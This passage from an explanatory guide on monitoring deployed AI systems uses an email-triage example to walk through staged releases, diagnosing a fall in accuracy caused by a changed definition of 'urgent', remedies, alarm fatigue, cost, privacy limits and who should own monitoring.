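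The firm can then send a small, random share of emails to the new version. Suppose that share is 5% of 1,000 emails a day, and staff correct every wrong label as they work. If the error rate is 10% for the old version and 15% for the new one, the firm has an 80% chance of detecting the difference after the new version has handled about 415 emails, which takes just over eight days. The new version would make about 21 extra mistakes in that time. Using it for all emails would cause 50 extra mistakes a day.

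Running two versions side by side also helps to separate behavioural drift from distribution shift. If customers start writing differently, both versions receive the new kind of email. If only the new version gets worse, the cause is probably the change made to it. When both versions share a memory store, the new version's mistakes can affect the old one, so each needs its own copy.

A small release is unlikely to reveal rare faults. A fault that affects one response in 10,000 has about a 4% chance of appearing in 415 emails.

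### From alarm to cause

Suppose staff check 400 random emails every week. The system has been getting about 360 of them right (90%), but this week it gets only 328 right (82%). Chance typically moves the figure by about 1.5 points, so it probably doesn't explain an 8-point fall.

Staff first check the measurement itself, because a fault there would undermine every later check. They rerun the scoring software on a stored week of data from the spring and get the same result as before. They also confirm that this week's sample was random. If an AI judge had done the scoring, they would have it rescore some old answers that people had already scored.

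Next they look for changes since the last normal week, including changes by other teams. The only one recorded is an update to a program that removes signatures from emails. They run 1,000 stored emails through the system with the old program and again with the new one, and 12 labels differ. Two runs with the old program differ on 11 labels, so the update had no visible effect.

The supplier has not announced any change, but it may have made one without saying so. Staff therefore compare the system's current labels for the 1,000 stored emails with the right answers on file. The system gets 899 right, compared with 900 when the firm approved it. This makes a change in the supplier's model unlikely. It also makes a fault in the instructions or settings unlikely, provided the test used the same ones as the live system.

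Staff then compare recent inputs with the reference sample. Lengths, senders and topics have hardly changed, and the system still flags about 26% of emails. A large change in the share of urgent emails would normally have changed that figure.

The remaining possibility is that the right answers have changed. This week's sample contains 72 errors. Half of them come from the sample's 40 reports of late deliveries, 36 of which the system wrongly labelled routine. The other 360 emails contain 36 errors, the usual 10%. Staff take 40 late-delivery reports from the spring and label them again without seeing the old labels. They mark all 40 as urgent, although they had marked them all as routine in the spring. A supervisor traces the change to the contract that redefined "urgent".

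Before closing the case, staff should check that this cause accounts for the whole fall. About four errors among 40 late-delivery reports would have been normal, so the new definition explains 32 extra errors. This matches the rise in total errors from an expected 40 to 72. If the definition had explained only 20, staff would have had to look for other causes. Causes can overlap, as Anthropic's three bugs did in 2025.

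This order puts relatively quick checks first, but staff can run several at once in an emergency. They can also restrict the system before they know the cause.

The contract was an approved change, but nobody had told the people who run the email system. The firm could require its sales and legal staff to tell them about any change to what counts as urgent, a rule like the one Finlayson and colleagues recommend for hospital IT departments.

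### Choosing a response

Rolling back to an earlier version would not help in this example because that version also treats late-delivery reports as routine. The firm can instead have people review those reports while it prepares a fix. At one minute each, reviewing 100 reports a day takes an hour and 40 minutes, compared with nearly 17 hours for all 1,000 emails.

The lasting fix is to add the new definition to the instructions, and that edit should go through change control like any other. Staff also have to correct the labels in the probe set. Suppose the new instructions work and the system now catches 90% of late-delivery reports. Its accuracy would appear to fall from 90% to 82% if it were scored against the old labels, and the board might reject a change that had solved the problem.

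| Cause | First response | Lasting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the monitor | Mark the affected readings as unreliable | Repair the monitor and rescore stored answers |
| Approved change with a bad effect | Roll back | Correct the change and add the failed cases to the probe set |
| Supplier's change | Use an earlier fixed version, if the supplier offers one, or restrict use | Adapt the instructions or change supplier |
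| New kinds of input | Send those cases to people | Retrain, or change the instructions, using newly labelled examples |
| New right answers | Send the affected cases to people | Correct the labels, then retrain or change the instructions |
| Harmful stored memories | Restore an earlier copy of the memory | Limit what the system may store |

Rollback requires a copy of everything that affected the old version's answers, including its documents and memories. It can't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending an email or paying a refund. For more consequential systems, the OCC's framework suggests that banks document and test how they would suspend the system, carry on without it and recover.

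Retraining usually takes longer than rollback and can introduce new faults, so a firm needs to test a retrained model as thoroughly as any other change. Human review is quick to start but needs enough staff, because a reviewer who has to approve a thousand emails a day may stop reading them carefully.

### Alarm fatigue, cost and unclear ownership

Alarm fatigue sets in when people receive so many false alarms that they stop responding. There is little evidence about it in drift monitoring beyond the account in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*. Rao and colleagues mention it only among users who are asked for feedback too often.

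Monitoring many measures can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a firm monitors 50 measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day. It should expect 15 false alarms in 30 days. If there is also one real problem a month, and the monitor always catches it, only one alarm in 16 is real. At two hours per investigation, staff spend 30 hours a month on false alarms and two on the real problem.

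The firm could rerun its probe set automatically after each input alarm and call staff only if the answers have changed. If this second test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the 15 false alarms would fall to about one. But the second test would miss a case like the late-delivery reports, so the firm would still need its weekly check of 400 emails.

That check takes nearly seven hours a week at one minute per email, and it would cost far more if the reviewers were doctors. Participants in NIST's workshops said some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that long agent tasks are especially expensive to check. They also reported difficulty hiring qualified people. One said suppliers have no reason to build monitoring until customers want it.

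Ownership is also often unclear. Workshop participants asked who is responsible for fixing a problem and who has the power to act on it. Developers may not know how customers use their models, and customers can't see inside those models. NIST held a later workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

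Within one firm, the late-delivery problem would have involved the monitoring staff, the IT department, the supplier and the sales team. Each could have correctly reported that its own part was working, so one named person needs the authority to investigate an alarm across all four.

### Privacy limits on reading user data

The triage above depended on old emails that staff could read, relabel and send through the system again. Many organisations can't keep such material freely. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even with names removed, the time and details of an agent's actions can help to identify its user.

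Suppose the email firm deletes messages after 30 days and notices a gradual decline after three months. The version records may show when the decline began, but staff can't rerun the emails from that time. The firm can keep a permanent probe set of synthetic emails, or real ones from customers who have agreed to this use. Customers who agree may write about different things from those who refuse, so staff should compare the set with current traffic.

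Systems such as Microsoft's drift monitor and Anthropic's Clio allow that comparison without showing analysts the original text. They can't determine the right answer to a particular email, so someone still has to read a sample or rely on corrections from the staff who handle the messages. The firm also has to protect its monitoring records. Under the OCC's framework, logs, prompts and answers are new data that a bank may need to govern.

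### One process or a separate team?

Some regulators and commentators think organisations can extend the processes they already have. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI can change risks that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance. NIST assumes in its draft overlay that impact analysis for AI can build on existing processes. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

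This approach is practical because a change board already has records, a schedule and the power to stop a release. A separate AI team might keep a second inventory that conflicts with the first, or discover a fault that it has no authority to fix. Rao and colleagues also point out that some of the necessary methods may already exist in other fields.

The main objection is that change management usually begins when someone proposes a change. In the late-delivery case, nobody proposed a change to the AI system, so the board would have had no proposal to review. Detecting the problem took random sampling, correct labels and someone who knew what the contract said. Rao and colleagues write that existing tools for monitoring software and traditional machine learning cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

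A team also has a conflict of interest if it releases a change and is the only one to judge the effects. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve asks for "effective challenge", which means criticism from objective experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. But it also says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its departments, so a bank could meet this aim without creating a new department.

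There is a stronger case for a separate monitoring role than for a separate process. Monitoring staff need the power to open an investigation when no change request exists, and to restrict a system if the results are bad enough. The fix can then go through the same board, tests and records as any other change.

The size of that role should depend on the harm a failure could cause. In an example from the OCC's framework, a simple, rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The email firm might need one person for a day a week, as long as someone who didn't write the instructions checks the results. A hospital that uses a model to decide which patients need urgent care would need clinicians, statisticians and someone on call.
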